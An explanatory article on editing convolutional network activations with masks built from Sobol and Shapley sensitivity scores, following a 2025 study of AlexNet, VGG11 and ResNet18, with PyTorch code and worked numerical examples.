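# Masking, inverting and rescaling activations in image classifiers to test which units drive accuracy

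## What it means to edit a classifier's activations and measure its accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, in which each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next layer. An activation is one of these numbers, computed at one place in one layer for one input image. An experimenter can overwrite activations partway through the computation, let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the label is still right. Repeating this for thousands of images gives the network's accuracy with the edit, which can be compared with its accuracy without the edit.

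Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, looked in three well-known networks for specialised units, which respond mainly to one kind of change in the image, such as blurring, a shift of hue or the erasure of a rectangle. They scored every activation for its sensitivity to each change, then checked the scores by multiplying the activations by masks and measuring accuracy. A mask is an array of multipliers, made from the scores, with the same shape as the activations. The raw mask uses the scores unchanged, the inverted mask reverses them, and the thresholded mask alters only the activations with high scores.

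### From an image to a prediction

The Stanford CS231n course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* use an example picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network receives the picture as 3 × 32 × 32 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The first layer contains filters, which are small blocks of weights, or numbers set by training. A filter that covers a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in three colours has 75 weights and one extra number, the bias. The layer multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 values in a patch of the image, sums the products, adds the bias and stores the result. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation.

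A 5 × 5 filter fits at 28 positions along each side of a 32 × 32 image, so each filter produces a 28 × 28 grid of activations. This grid is called a channel, a feature map or an activation map. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), describes a layer with six such filters, which outputs a 6 × 28 × 28 array, or 4,704 activations, for each image.

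ReLU and pooling usually follow. ReLU replaces every negative activation with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling shrinks each grid, for example from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 by keeping only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. The next convolutional layer applies its own filters, which extend through all six channels of the previous layer, so a change to one channel can affect every channel of the next layer.

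The network ends with at least one fully connected layer, in which every output depends on all of the layer's inputs. The last of these layers produces a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The whole computation from pixels to class scores is called a forward pass.

### Positions, channels and weights

A position is a single activation in the 6 × 28 × 28 array, identified by its channel, row and column. Editing a position changes one of the array's 4,704 numbers, whereas editing a channel changes all 784 numbers that one filter produced.

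Editing weights differs from editing activations because it can't target a single region of a channel, such as the top left corner. All 784 positions in a channel come from the same 75 weights and the same bias, so changing any of these 76 numbers affects the entire channel. The size of the effect at each position depends on the content of its patch.

Some edits have the same effect whether they are made to weights or activations. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed filters by setting all their weights and biases to zero, which in a plain convolutional layer gives the same result as setting the channel to zero. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 0.5 likewise halves its channel after ReLU. But Kharyuk and colleagues have a separate score for each position, so their masks have to act on activations, because a filter's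 weights are shared across positions and can't apply a different multiplier at each one.

### Changing activations during a forward pass

Software libraries for neural networks let a user attach a function, a hook, to a layer. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* documents the version that attaches to all layers at once. The library runs the hook each time a layer has computed its output, and if the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output. The following layers receive the replacement and carry on as usual. In *Instrumenting and modifying forward pass*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, the hook sits on a single layer and multiplies its output by 100. A mask needs only a small variation on that:

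```python
def apply_mask(module, inputs, output):
    return output * mask

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(apply_mask)
scores = model(images)     # forward pass with the edit
handle.remove()
scores = model(images)     # forward pass without it
```

The edit is reversible because it doesn't change the weights. The network computes activations afresh for each image, so once the hook is removed, the same image yields the same class scores as before. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* notes that some layers behave differently in training and testing, so the user has to switch the model to evaluation mode. In training mode, batch normalisation, which rescales activations, updates running averages of its inputs. A forward pass with an edit would alter those averages, and they would stay altered after the hook was removed.

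Experimenters read and edit activations at a checkpoint, which Kharyuk and colleagues define as the point where they gather the activations of the preceding block of layers. A checkpoint may follow a convolution, pooling or a whole group of layers, and its position in the network determines what a channel there represents.

### The question and the measure

The experimenter changes certain units, keeps the weights, the test images and the other activations at the same checkpoint fixed, and measures how many more images the network misclassifies. A unit is whatever the edit selects, whether a position or a channel. Activations in later layers still change because the network computes them from the edited ones, which is how the edit affects the class scores.

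The usual test images are the validation set of the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. It contains 50,000 labelled photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes, and the network is not trained on them. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class gets the highest score. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes. Random guessing would get a top-1 accuracy of 0.1% and a top-5 accuracy of 0.5%.

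Kharyuk and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy under their masks, while Cheney and colleagues mainly reported top-5 accuracy. This matters when comparing the studies, because a drop of ten percentage points in top-1 accuracy does not indicate the same amount of damage as a ten-point drop in top-5 accuracy.

On 50,000 images, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy is a net loss of 500 correct predictions. An edit that makes 900 correct predictions wrong and 400 wrong predictions correct would cause this drop. Accuracy depends only on the order of the class scores, so if the layer in the forum example were the last layer of a classifier, multiplying its output by 100 would change every score but not top-1 accuracy.

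An experimenter can also change the image instead of the network. Kharyuk and colleagues did this first, and found that converting images to greyscale cut the top-1 accuracy of AlexNet, the oldest of their three networks, from 56.3% to 34.0%. Mirroring the images left it at 56.2%. These results show that AlexNet depends far more on colour than on left-right orientation, but not where in the network that dependence lies, which experimenters try to find by editing activations.

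### The analogy with brain lesions

The approach is modelled on neuroscience. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, trace the deliberate removal of brain tissue in animals to Jean Pierre Flourens in the 1820s. The reasoning is that a recording can show that a region's activity varies with a behaviour, but only interfering with the region can show that the behaviour depends on it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting neural networks, classes ablation as the same kind of method. Ablation removes a unit's influence by replacing its activation with something uninformative, such as zero or an average.

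Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, applied the idea to artificial networks at the end of the 1980s. They defined the relevance of unit *i* as

relevance of *i* = error without unit *i* − error with unit *i*

and gave each unit a coefficient that multiplies its output, where 0 silences the unit and 1 leaves it as it is. A mask is a large set of such coefficients, which may also lie between 0 and 1 or above 1. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, later made systematic use of ablation in trained image classifiers: they clamped single units or whole channels to zero, in activations and not in weights, and recorded how performance fell. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) argued for the method explicitly from its record in animal brains.

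Interventions are much easier to control in an artificial network than in a living brain. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult, whereas in a network an experimenter can silence any unit and record the response of every other. Kharyuk and colleagues liken their masks to the "reversible brain damage" caused by a locally injected drug. According to Bell and Bultitude, a typical drug of this sort takes 10 to 20 minutes to reach full effect and some hours to wear off, and can leave traces for a day. It also spreads through the tissue, and how far is hard to verify. A mask takes effect immediately, changes only the selected activations, and stops when the experimenter removes the hook.

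Greater precision still leaves open how to interpret the result. Bell and Bultitude describe a case in which two ways of disabling the same brain region had opposite effects. Patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields, an area involved in controlling eye movements, were worse at suppressing those movements, while temporarily inactivating the area with magnetic pulses made people better at it. Setting a channel to zero, halving it and raising it by half are also different interventions, and they may give different estimates of how much the channel matters.

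### The three networks

Kharyuk and colleagues ran their experiments on AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. AlexNet is the eight-layer network that demonstrated the potential of convolutional networks on ImageNet in 2012. VGG11 is a plain stack of eleven layers with weights, and has by far the most parameters (weights and biases) of the three. ResNet18 has eighteen such layers and also has skip connections. A skip connection carries a block's input around the block's layers and adds it to their output, so that later layers can reuse an earlier representation. An edit inside a block therefore leaves the copy of the input on the skip connection intact. An edit made after the addition affects both that copy and the output of the block's layers.

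| Network | Parameters | Top-1, Kharyuk and colleagues | Top-1, PyTorch | Top-5, Kharyuk and colleagues | Activations at all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 56.31% | 56.52% | 78.95% | 205,672 |
| VGG11 | 132.9 million | 68.88% | 69.02% | 88.54% | 1,539,560 |
| ResNet18 | 11.7 million | 69.67% | 69.76% | 89.00% | 553,448 |

The accuracies are for unedited networks and unaltered images. Kharyuk and colleagues report top-1 figures that are at most about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 100 images, below those PyTorch publishes for its pretrained versions. Differences in how each group resized and rescaled the images could easily explain the gap. It doesn't matter as long as the baseline for an edit is an unedited run of the same set-up rather than a published number.

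These networks are old, so the masks' effects in AlexNet may not carry over to current models. According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and transformers, a different architecture, took over from 2021. The best model in PyTorch's table reaches a top-1 accuracy of 88.6%.

ResNet18, for example, has six checkpoints. The first comes after the initial pooling layer and has 64 channels of 56 × 56 positions. The next three follow the first three groups of blocks and have 64 channels of 56 × 56, 128 of 28 × 28 and 256 of 14 × 14. The fifth comes after a final pooling step that reduces each of 512 channels to a single position, and the sixth consists of the 1,000 class scores. Testing these activations one at a time, as the definition by Mozer and Smolensky would require, would mean running the 50,000 validation images more than half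 a million times. A mask changes many activations in a single run, so the resulting accuracy measures their combined effect. Kharyuk and colleagues applied masks only at convolutional checkpoints. They left out the class scores, because that layer decides the prediction directly, and in AlexNet and VGG11 they also left out the other fully connected layers.

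## Scoring units by their sensitivity to changes in the image

Building a mask requires a number for every activation. Kharyuk and colleagues calculated these numbers using sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics that traces variation in a calculation's output back to its inputs. Here the output is a single activation, and the inputs are the aspects of the image that the experimenter controls. For example, the sensitivity score for greyscale is the share of the activation's variance that comes from converting images to greyscale.

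### The variables

Kharyuk and colleagues treat the activation at one position as a function *f* of several variables. Most of these are parameters of the augmentations, such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of a blur. The others are the class of the image, the data partition (half of the images come from the network's training data and half from the validation set), and the order of the augmentations. Order matters because erasing an upright rectangle and then rotating the image leaves a tilted rectangle, while rotating first leaves an upright one.

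Some augmentations have several parameters. Erasing has four: the rectangle's size, its proportions and the two coordinates of its centre. Kharyuk and colleagues merge these into a single variable, so a set of five augmentations gives eight variables in all, and a set of seven gives ten. No variable represents the individual photograph, so differences between two pictures of the same class get no separate score.

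### Dividing up the variance

With only two variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the activation splits into four parts:

f₀ = E[f]

f₁(x₁) = E[f | x₁] − f₀

f₂(x₂) = E[f | x₂] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)

E[f] is the average activation over all images, and E[f | x₁] is the average over the images with a given value of *x*₁. So f₁ is the effect of *x*₁ alone, f₂ is the effect of *x*₂ alone, and f₁₂ is the interaction between *x*₁ and *x*₂, which is what remains of *f* after subtracting E[f], f₁ and f₂. The four parts add up to *f* by construction.

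The variance of *f* is the average of (f − f₀)², or (f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂)². Multiplying out the square gives three squared terms and three cross terms, such as 2f₁f₂. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent, the average of f₁f₂ is the average of f₁ times the average of f₂, and both of these are zero. The cross terms with f₁₂ also disappear, because f₁₂ averages to zero over *x*₂ for any fixed *x*₁, and the other way round. This leaves

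V = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂

where V is the variance of the activation and the terms on the right are the variances of f₁, f₂ and f₁₂. With more variables there is one term V_u for every group *u* of variables, which makes 255 terms for eight variables and 1,023 for ten.

### Three scores

The first-order Sobol index counts only the variance that a variable explains by itself:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / V = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / V

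The total Sobol index also counts every interaction that involves the variable:

Tᵢ = (sum of V_u over all groups u that contain i) / V = E[Var(f | x₋ᵢ)] / V

Here *x*₋ᵢ stands for all the variables except *x*ᵢ, so the expression on the right is the average variance that remains when only *x*ᵢ can change, as a share of V.

The Shapley effect divides each interaction equally among the variables that take part in it. For independent variables, Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the formula

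φᵢ = (sum of V_u / |u| over all groups u that contain i) / V

where |u| is the number of variables in the group. The result always lies between Sᵢ and Tᵢ.

The Shapley effect comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members. The members here are the variables, and the earnings are the variance they explain. The general definition also covers variables that are not independent:

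φᵢ = sum over all groups u without i of [ |u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d! ] × [ c(u and i) − c(u) ]

In this formula *d* is the number of variables and c(u) = Var(E[f | x_u]) / V, the share of the variance that group *u* explains. The factorials turn the sum into an average. Suppose the variables join the team one at a time. The explained share rises when *x*ᵢ joins, and φᵢ is the average rise over all possible joining orders. (These have nothing to do with the order of the augmentations.)

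### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter can convert an image to greyscale and can blur it, each with a probability of one half and independently of the other. One activation takes these values:

| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 17 | 3 |
| Blurred | 11 | 9 |

The mean is 10. The deviations from it are 7, −7, 1 and −1, so the variance is (49 + 49 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 25.

The average activation is 14 for colour images and 6 for greyscale ones. Both are 4 away from the mean, so greyscale alone accounts for a variance of 16. The average is 10 for both sharp and blurred images, so blur alone accounts for none of it. The remaining 9 comes from the interaction, because blurring lowers the activation by 6 in a colour image and raises it by 6 in a greyscale one.

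| Score | Greyscale | Blur | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Total Sobol index | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Shapley effect | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

Averaging over the joining orders gives the same Shapley effects. Greyscale explains 64% of the variance if it joins first and 100% if it joins after blur, so its Shapley effect is the average, 82%.

Blur changes the activation in every image, but its first-order index is zero because the changes cancel out on average. The total index includes these changes, but it counts the whole interaction twice, once for each augmentation, so the column adds up to more than one. A raw mask for blur would multiply this activation by 0, 0.36 or 0.18, depending on which score the experimenter chose.

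### The two sets of augmentations

Kharyuk and colleagues analysed two sets of augmentations separately. For each augmentation, the table gives the range of each random parameter and AlexNet's top-1 accuracy on validation images altered by that augmentation alone. AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered images is 56.3%.

| Set | Augmentation | Random parameters | AlexNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Erasing a rectangle | centre, scale factor 0.02 to 0.33, aspect ratio 0.3 to 3.3 | 39.7% |
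| 1 | Sharpening | none (fixed factor of 1.5) | 55.9% |
| 1 | Rolling (shifting all pixels) | up to a fifth of the width and height | 50.4% |
| 1 | Greyscale | none | 34.0% |
| 1 | Gaussian blur | blur width 0.1 to 2 | 45.1% |
| 2 | Brightness | factor 0.1 to 2.5 | 49.6% |
| 2 | Contrast | factor 0.01 to 3.5 | 46.3% |
| 2 | Saturation | factor 0.01 to 3.5 | 47.0% |
| 2 | Hue | shift of −0.5 to 0.5 | 33.9% |
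| 2 | Horizontal flip | none | 56.2% |
| 2 | Rotation, then cropping | −10 to 10 degrees | 49.1% |
| 2 | Blurring an ellipse | position, angle and size of the ellipse | 55.0% |

The scores depend on how widely each image property is varied. Rotation never exceeds ten degrees, while the contrast factor runs from almost no contrast to three and a half times the original. A wider range of angles would probably raise the rotation scores and lower the others in the set, because the scores are shares of one total. For the same reason, a score of 0.3 in the set of five is not quite equivalent to 0.3 in the set of seven.

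### Two ways of drawing the images

For the Sobol indices, Kharyuk and colleagues randomly drew a partition and a class to select an image, then an order for the augmentations, then the parameters of each one, and applied the augmentations in that order. Augmentations without parameters, such as the horizontal flip, had an on-off switch instead. No variable restricts the values of another, so the variables are independent and the variance divides up as shown above. However, each image undergoes several changes at once and may no longer resemble the photographs that the network normally classifies.

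For the Shapley effects, the program drew a number between 0 and 1 for each augmentation and applied the augmentation only if the number exceeded a threshold. Otherwise, it set the augmentation's parameters to neutral values that leave the image unchanged. This switch reduces the number of changes combined in one image, but it also makes the parameters depend on whether the augmentation is on. For example, the rotation angle must be zero when rotation is off.

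Owen and Prieur describe how such impossible combinations, or "holes", interfere with pick-freeze, the usual method of estimating Sobol indices. Pick-freeze holds some variables fixed and draws new values for the rest. If it holds the rotation switch at "off", there is no other angle to draw.

Dependence between inputs also makes the scores harder to interpret. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, consider a function that returns *x*₁, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The Shapley effect of *x*₂ is ρ²/2, so a correlation of 0.8 gives it a score of 0.32 although the function doesn't use it. The first-order Sobol index of *x*₂ is 0.64 and its total index is zero, whereas the total index is usually at least as large as the first-order index. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*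 (2026) lists as a limitation that Shapley effects can't distinguish dependence from interaction.

This limitation matters less for the masks, because the dependence stays within each augmentation. The rotation switch constrains the rotation angle, but neither is related to erasing or blurring. Some of the effect of an augmentation's switch can therefore be credited to its parameters, or the reverse, but both contribute to the same score. An augmentation that has no effect on an activation can't be credited with the effect of one that does.

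The Sobol indices and the Shapley effects in this study describe different collections of images. A Shapley effect is guaranteed to lie between the first-order and total Sobol indices only if all three describe the same collection, so these scores need not follow that rule.

Both methods need many images. Each Sobol estimate used N × (2*d* + 2) images, where *d* is the number of variables and N was 131,072 for AlexNet and ResNet18 and 32,768 for VGG11. For the first set, that makes 2.4 million samples per activation in AlexNet and ResNet18 and 590,000 in VGG11. The Shapley effects took between 490,000 samples (VGG11, first set) and 5.2 million (AlexNet, second set), even though Kharyuk and colleagues averaged over only 128 or 256 random joining orders instead of all of them. One forward pass gives a value for every activation in the network, so the number of forward passes is roughly the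 same as the number of samples per activation.

### How the scores came out

In all three networks the first-order index for class rose with depth. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, which occur in pictures of almost anything, whereas the last layers have to separate the classes. The share due to augmentations mostly fell towards the output, although in some cases sensitivity increased with depth. One channel in the third group of blocks in ResNet18 was still clearly sensitive to rolling and to the blurred ellipse.

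Scores also differed between positions in the same channel. For rolling, the first-order indices formed bars along the borders of the grid, while scores for the blurred ellipse formed a blob. These differences are useful for a mask with a separate multiplier at each position, and averaging the scores over the channel would lose them.

Channels often scored high for more than one augmentation. Those with high first-order indices or Shapley effects for greyscale also tended to have high ones for saturation or hue, which makes sense because removing all saturation from an image makes it greyscale. A mask for greyscale therefore can't isolate units that respond only to the loss of colour.

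The order of the augmentations had low first-order indices and low Shapley effects but high total indices, so it acted mainly through interactions with other variables. When many variables interact, most of them can have a high total index at once, so the index no longer singles out particular units. Kharyuk and colleagues dropped the total index when they looked for classes especially sensitive to one augmentation, because they considered it less specific.

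Kharyuk and colleagues describe the scores as generally skewed and non-uniform. The first-order indices can be small. In the final layer of AlexNet, which has one activation for each of the 1,000 classes, the five activations most sensitive to erasing had indices of 0.03 to 0.06, and the highest index for sharpening was 0.03. Some values in VGG11 were larger, such as 0.21 for the effect of saturation on "cliff dwelling". They warn that their results are approximate, which is a particular concern for an index of 0.01 or 0.02.

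The Shapley effects were about ten times larger than the first-order indices. AlexNet's five highest Shapley effects for erasing ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, and none belonged to a class in the top five by first-order index. The top five by first-order index were "screen", "television", "monitor", "lighter" and "pedestal", mostly rectangular objects that look somewhat like the erased patch. The top five by Shapley effect were "rock python", "magnetic compass", "paperknife", "maraca" and "ladle". Interactions account for part of the difference in size, and the two sampling schemes may account for some of the rest. Anyone who describes units as "most sensitive to erasing" therefore has to specify the score. The same choice of score arises at the convolutional checkpoints, where the masks act.

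### Sensitivity is not usefulness

Kharyuk and colleagues found no connection between the units most sensitive to a given augmentation and those with the highest variance. They also found none with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. One AlexNet channel, for instance, was highly sensitive to greyscale where its coefficient of variation was low. This is not so surprising, because the scores are proportions. If all four activations in the worked example were a thousand times smaller, the variance would be a million times smaller and every score would stay the same. A high score can therefore belong to an activation that barely changes. If an activation never changes, its variance is zero and the score is undefined.

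The calculation also leaves out everything after the checkpoint, including the weights of the later layers and the network's prediction. If every weight connecting a channel to the next layer were zero, the channel's activations could still have a greyscale score of 0.9, but editing them could not change the label. Sobol indices can measure influence on the prediction if the prediction is the output under study. Fel, Cadène and colleagues use them this way in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* to estimate how much each region of an image contributes. Kharyuk and colleagues instead measure how augmentations affect activations inside the network, and use the masks to test how units affect the prediction.

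Units can be sensitive to a change in the image that has little effect on accuracy. Horizontal flipping, for example, hardly affected AlexNet's accuracy, yet the Shapley effects for flipping formed clear spatial patterns at the convolutional checkpoints. This is probably because flipping moves objects to the other side of the image, which changes the content at individual positions, but the later layers still recognise the object.

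A low score for an augmentation doesn't indicate that a unit is dispensable. A unit that responds to dogs whether the image is in colour, greyscale or blurred would score low for both changes, but might be one of the most useful in the network.

The score for class is more relevant to classification, but it can also mislead. A unit might have an average activation of 1 for one class and 0 for the other 999, while everything else about the image adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. The unit would identify its class almost perfectly. But because the class is so rare, the differences between class averages have a variance of only about 0.001, compared with 0.01 from everything else, so the first-order index for class is only 0.09. The same unit would score very high on class selectivity, which compares a unit's response to its preferred class with its response to the others. A variance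 share also doesn't measure a unit's relevance to the task or how easily the remaining units could replace it, which other scores estimate.

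## Building the raw, inverted and thresholded masks

A mask replaces the activation *a* at each position with *m* × *a*, where the multiplier *m* comes from the position's sensitivity score *s*. Kharyuk and colleagues turned scores into multipliers in three ways:

raw mask: m = s

inverted mask: m = 1 − s

thresholded mask: m = α if s is above the q-th quantile of the scores, otherwise m = 1

The q-th quantile is the value that a fraction *q* of the scores fall below, so q = 0.9 selects the top tenth of positions and q = 0.5 the top half. Kharyuk and colleagues used 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for *q*, and 0, 0.5 and 1.5 for α. An α of 0 removes the selected activations, 0.5 halves them (damping) and 1.5 raises them by half (gain). Each variable has fifteen thresholded masks, one raw mask and one inverted mask for each type of score, for a total of 918 masks per network.

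In PyTorch, the masks take a few lines:

```python
score = score.nan_to_num(0).clamp(0, 1)

raw = score
inverted = 1 - score

cut = score.quantile(q)       # over all positions at the checkpoint
thresholded = torch.where(score > cut, alpha, 1.0)
```

The first line prevents two numerical problems. An activation that never changes has an undefined score, which, if used as a multiplier, would spread through the later layers and corrupt the class scores. Sampling error can also make small first-order indices slightly negative, and a negative multiplier would flip the sign of the activation.

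### A worked example

Suppose a checkpoint has five positions. The score of class A is the sum of the first two activations, and the score of class B is the sum of the third and fourth. The fifth activation feeds into neither class. For one image, the masks have these effects:

| | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | | |
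| Unedited activation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | **6** | 4 |
| Raw mask | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | **4.8** | 0.5 |
| Inverted mask | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0 | 1.2 | **3.5** |
| Thresholded, q = 0.6, α = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Thresholded, q = 0.6, α = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | **4** |
| Thresholded, q = 0.6, α = 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | **9** | 4 |

The unedited network predicts A. The raw mask keeps most of the activation at positions 1 and 2, which have the highest scores and support A, so the prediction stays the same. The inverted mask instead keeps most of the activation at position 4, and the prediction changes to B.

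With q = 0.6, the cut falls between 0.5 and 0.6, so the thresholded mask selects positions 1 and 2. Removing or halving them makes the classifier predict B, and raising them by half makes it predict A by a wider margin. With q = 0.8, the mask selects only position 1. Removing it still makes the classifier predict B, by 4 to 2, but halving it ties the two classes at 4.

If the correct label is A, this image counts as an error under the inverted mask and under the two thresholded masks with q = 0.6 that weaken the selected activations. The raw mask cuts B's score from 4 to 0.5 and A's from 6 to 4.8, but top-1 accuracy doesn't change because A still has the higher score.

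### The quantile selects positions, not channels

Kharyuk and colleagues took the quantile over all the scores at a checkpoint, so a mask can edit only part of a channel. For example, two channels might have four positions each, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 in the first and 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 in the second. A mask for the top quarter edits two positions, both in the first channel. Choosing the channel with the higher average score would instead select the second, with 0.55 against 0.45.

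The first checkpoint of ResNet18 has 200,704 positions, so a mask with q = 0.9 edits about 20,070 of them. Six or seven whole channels contain that many positions, but the mask may spread them over all 64 channels. The first-order scores for rolling formed bars along the borders of the grid, so they would tend to select positions there rather than in the centre. After ResNet18's final pooling step, each channel has only one position, and a mask with the same q edits 51 whole channels.

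The cut is also relative to the checkpoint. Scores for most augmentations get smaller towards the output of the network, so a score of 0.02 might be above the cut at a late checkpoint and below it at an early one. A thresholded mask edits its quota of positions even where no position is very sensitive. The advantage is that, for a given *q*, the masks for erasing and for sharpening edit nearly the same number of positions, whatever the typical size of their scores.

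Masks that select the same number of positions can still affect different amounts of activation. In the worked example, the mask selects two of the five positions, and those two hold 6 of the 10 units of activation. If it had selected positions 3 and 5 instead, it would have affected only 1 unit.

A mask selects the same positions for every image, regardless of how strongly those positions respond. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) made the selection depend on the input. They studied language models and used "neuron" to mean a single number in a layer's output. For each neuron, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values over texts about one concept, such as sports. They then edited the neuron only when its value fell between μ − τσ and μ + τσ, where τ sets the width of the range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other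 concepts than masking the neuron for all inputs.

Their result suggests that one unit can serve several purposes at different levels of activation, at least in language models. A mask built from sensitivity scores can't separate these levels. If position 1 has an activation of 4 for one image and 1 for another, an α of 0.5 reduces them to 2 and 0.5, even if only the higher level relates to greyscale.

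### An ambiguity in the thresholded mask

Kharyuk and colleagues print the formula for the thresholded mask in a form that allows another interpretation:

thr(x) = αx if x is in the top quantile, otherwise thr(x) = x

They introduce it as a thresholded version of the "raw values", which are the sensitivity scores. Taken literally, this makes *x* a score, so the multiplier is αs for the selected positions and *s* for the others. But in the caption of their table on single-class sensitivity, they write that they multiplied the activations with the highest scores by 1.5. In that case, the multiplier is α for the selected positions and 1 for the others, as in the definition above.

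The two versions can lead to opposite predictions. These are the multipliers in the worked example for q = 0.6 and α = 0.5:

| | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption: α or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **4** |
| Literal formula: αs or s | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **2.4** | 0.5 |

Under the literal formula, positions 3 and 4 lose most of their activation because their scores are low, although the mask doesn't select them. The two versions happen to agree on the winner for the other two values of α. When α is 0, B wins by 4 to 0 in one version and by 0.5 to 0 in the other. When α is 1.5, A wins by 9 to 4 and by 7.2 to 0.5, respectively.

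The caption's version is more plausible. Kharyuk and colleagues call an α above 1 a gain, but under the literal formula an α of 1.5 would strengthen an activation only if its score were above two thirds. An activation with a first-order index of 0.05 would be multiplied by 0.075, which removes over 90% of it. An α of 1 should leave activations unchanged, but in the literal formula it gives the raw mask. The discrepancy may just be loose notation, because the formula and the caption agree if *x* stands for the activation and the condition refers to that activation's score.

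*[ILSVRC] Data for "Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks"* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025), a data record published a month before the paper, links to the source code and provides the networks, the sensitivity scores and the class scores that the networks produced under the masks. With these, anyone can rebuild a mask with α = 0.5 in both versions, run a few of the same images through the masked networks, and see which version reproduces the stored class scores.

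### Raw and inverted masks differ in strength

The raw mask keeps more of the activation at sensitive positions, and the inverted mask keeps more at insensitive ones. Their multipliers at each position add up to 1, so the two edited activations add up to the original. The split is even only when the score is 0.5. With a score of 0.02, the raw mask removes 98% of the activation and the inverted mask removes 2%.

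The worked example hides this problem because its scores are large and varied. The raw mask leaves 5.3 of the 10 units of activation and the inverted mask leaves 4.7, which makes the comparison fairly even. Dividing every score by 50 keeps the positions in the same order of sensitivity, but changes one of the predictions:

| Scores | Raw mask, A to B | Inverted mask, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | **4.8** to 0.5 | 1.2 to **3.5** |
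| Divided by 50 | **0.096** to 0.010 | **5.904** to 3.990 |

The inverted mask now barely alters the activations, and the network predicts A again. It also still predicts A with the raw mask, but only because this small network has no biases. Suppose class B has a bias of 1. The unedited network still predicts A, by 6 to 5, as does the network with the raw mask and the original scores, by 4.8 to 1.5. With the raw mask and the smaller scores, it predicts B, by 1.010 to 0.096, and almost all of B's score comes from the bias.

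The same thing can happen in a real network. If a mask shrinks nearly all activations to almost nothing, the later layers compute their output mainly from biases, which are the same for every image. The network may then assign the same class to nearly all images, and a network that always predicts the same class has a top-1 accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet. Small scores should therefore produce very low accuracy under the raw mask and almost normal accuracy under the inverted mask, even if they were assigned to positions at random. This makes the difference between the two accuracies poor evidence that sensitive positions matter less than insensitive ones.

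The choice of score also affects how strongly the mask acts. Shapley effects in AlexNet's final layer were about ten times larger than first-order indices. If the ratio is similar at the convolutional checkpoints, a raw mask made from Shapley effects would preserve far more of the activations than one made from first-order indices, regardless of which score better identifies specialised units.

Thresholded masks avoid this problem because they use only the order of the scores. Dividing the scores by 50 would not change which two positions are selected or any thresholded result in the example. An experimenter could make the raw and inverted masks depend only on order too by replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks from 0 to 1. The five positions would then have raw multipliers of 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.5, and the average multiplier would be 0.5 for both masks. The two masks could still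 remove different amounts of activation, because that also depends on which positions have large activations.

### Scaling everything and scaling zeros

The damage from a mask also depends on how much its multipliers vary. If every multiplier at a checkpoint is the same positive number *c*, a ReLU network without biases makes the same prediction as before. A convolution only multiplies and adds, so its output is *c* times as large. ReLU preserves the factor:

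ReLU(c × z) = c × ReLU(z) for c > 0

Pooling preserves it too, because the largest value in a block and the average of a block both scale with *c*. All class scores are multiplied by *c*, so their order stays the same. In the worked example, halving all five activations keeps A ahead of B, 3 to 2, while halving only the first two puts B ahead, 4 to 3. In such a network, a raw mask with a score of 0.02 at every position would remove 98% of the activation without changing top-1 accuracy.

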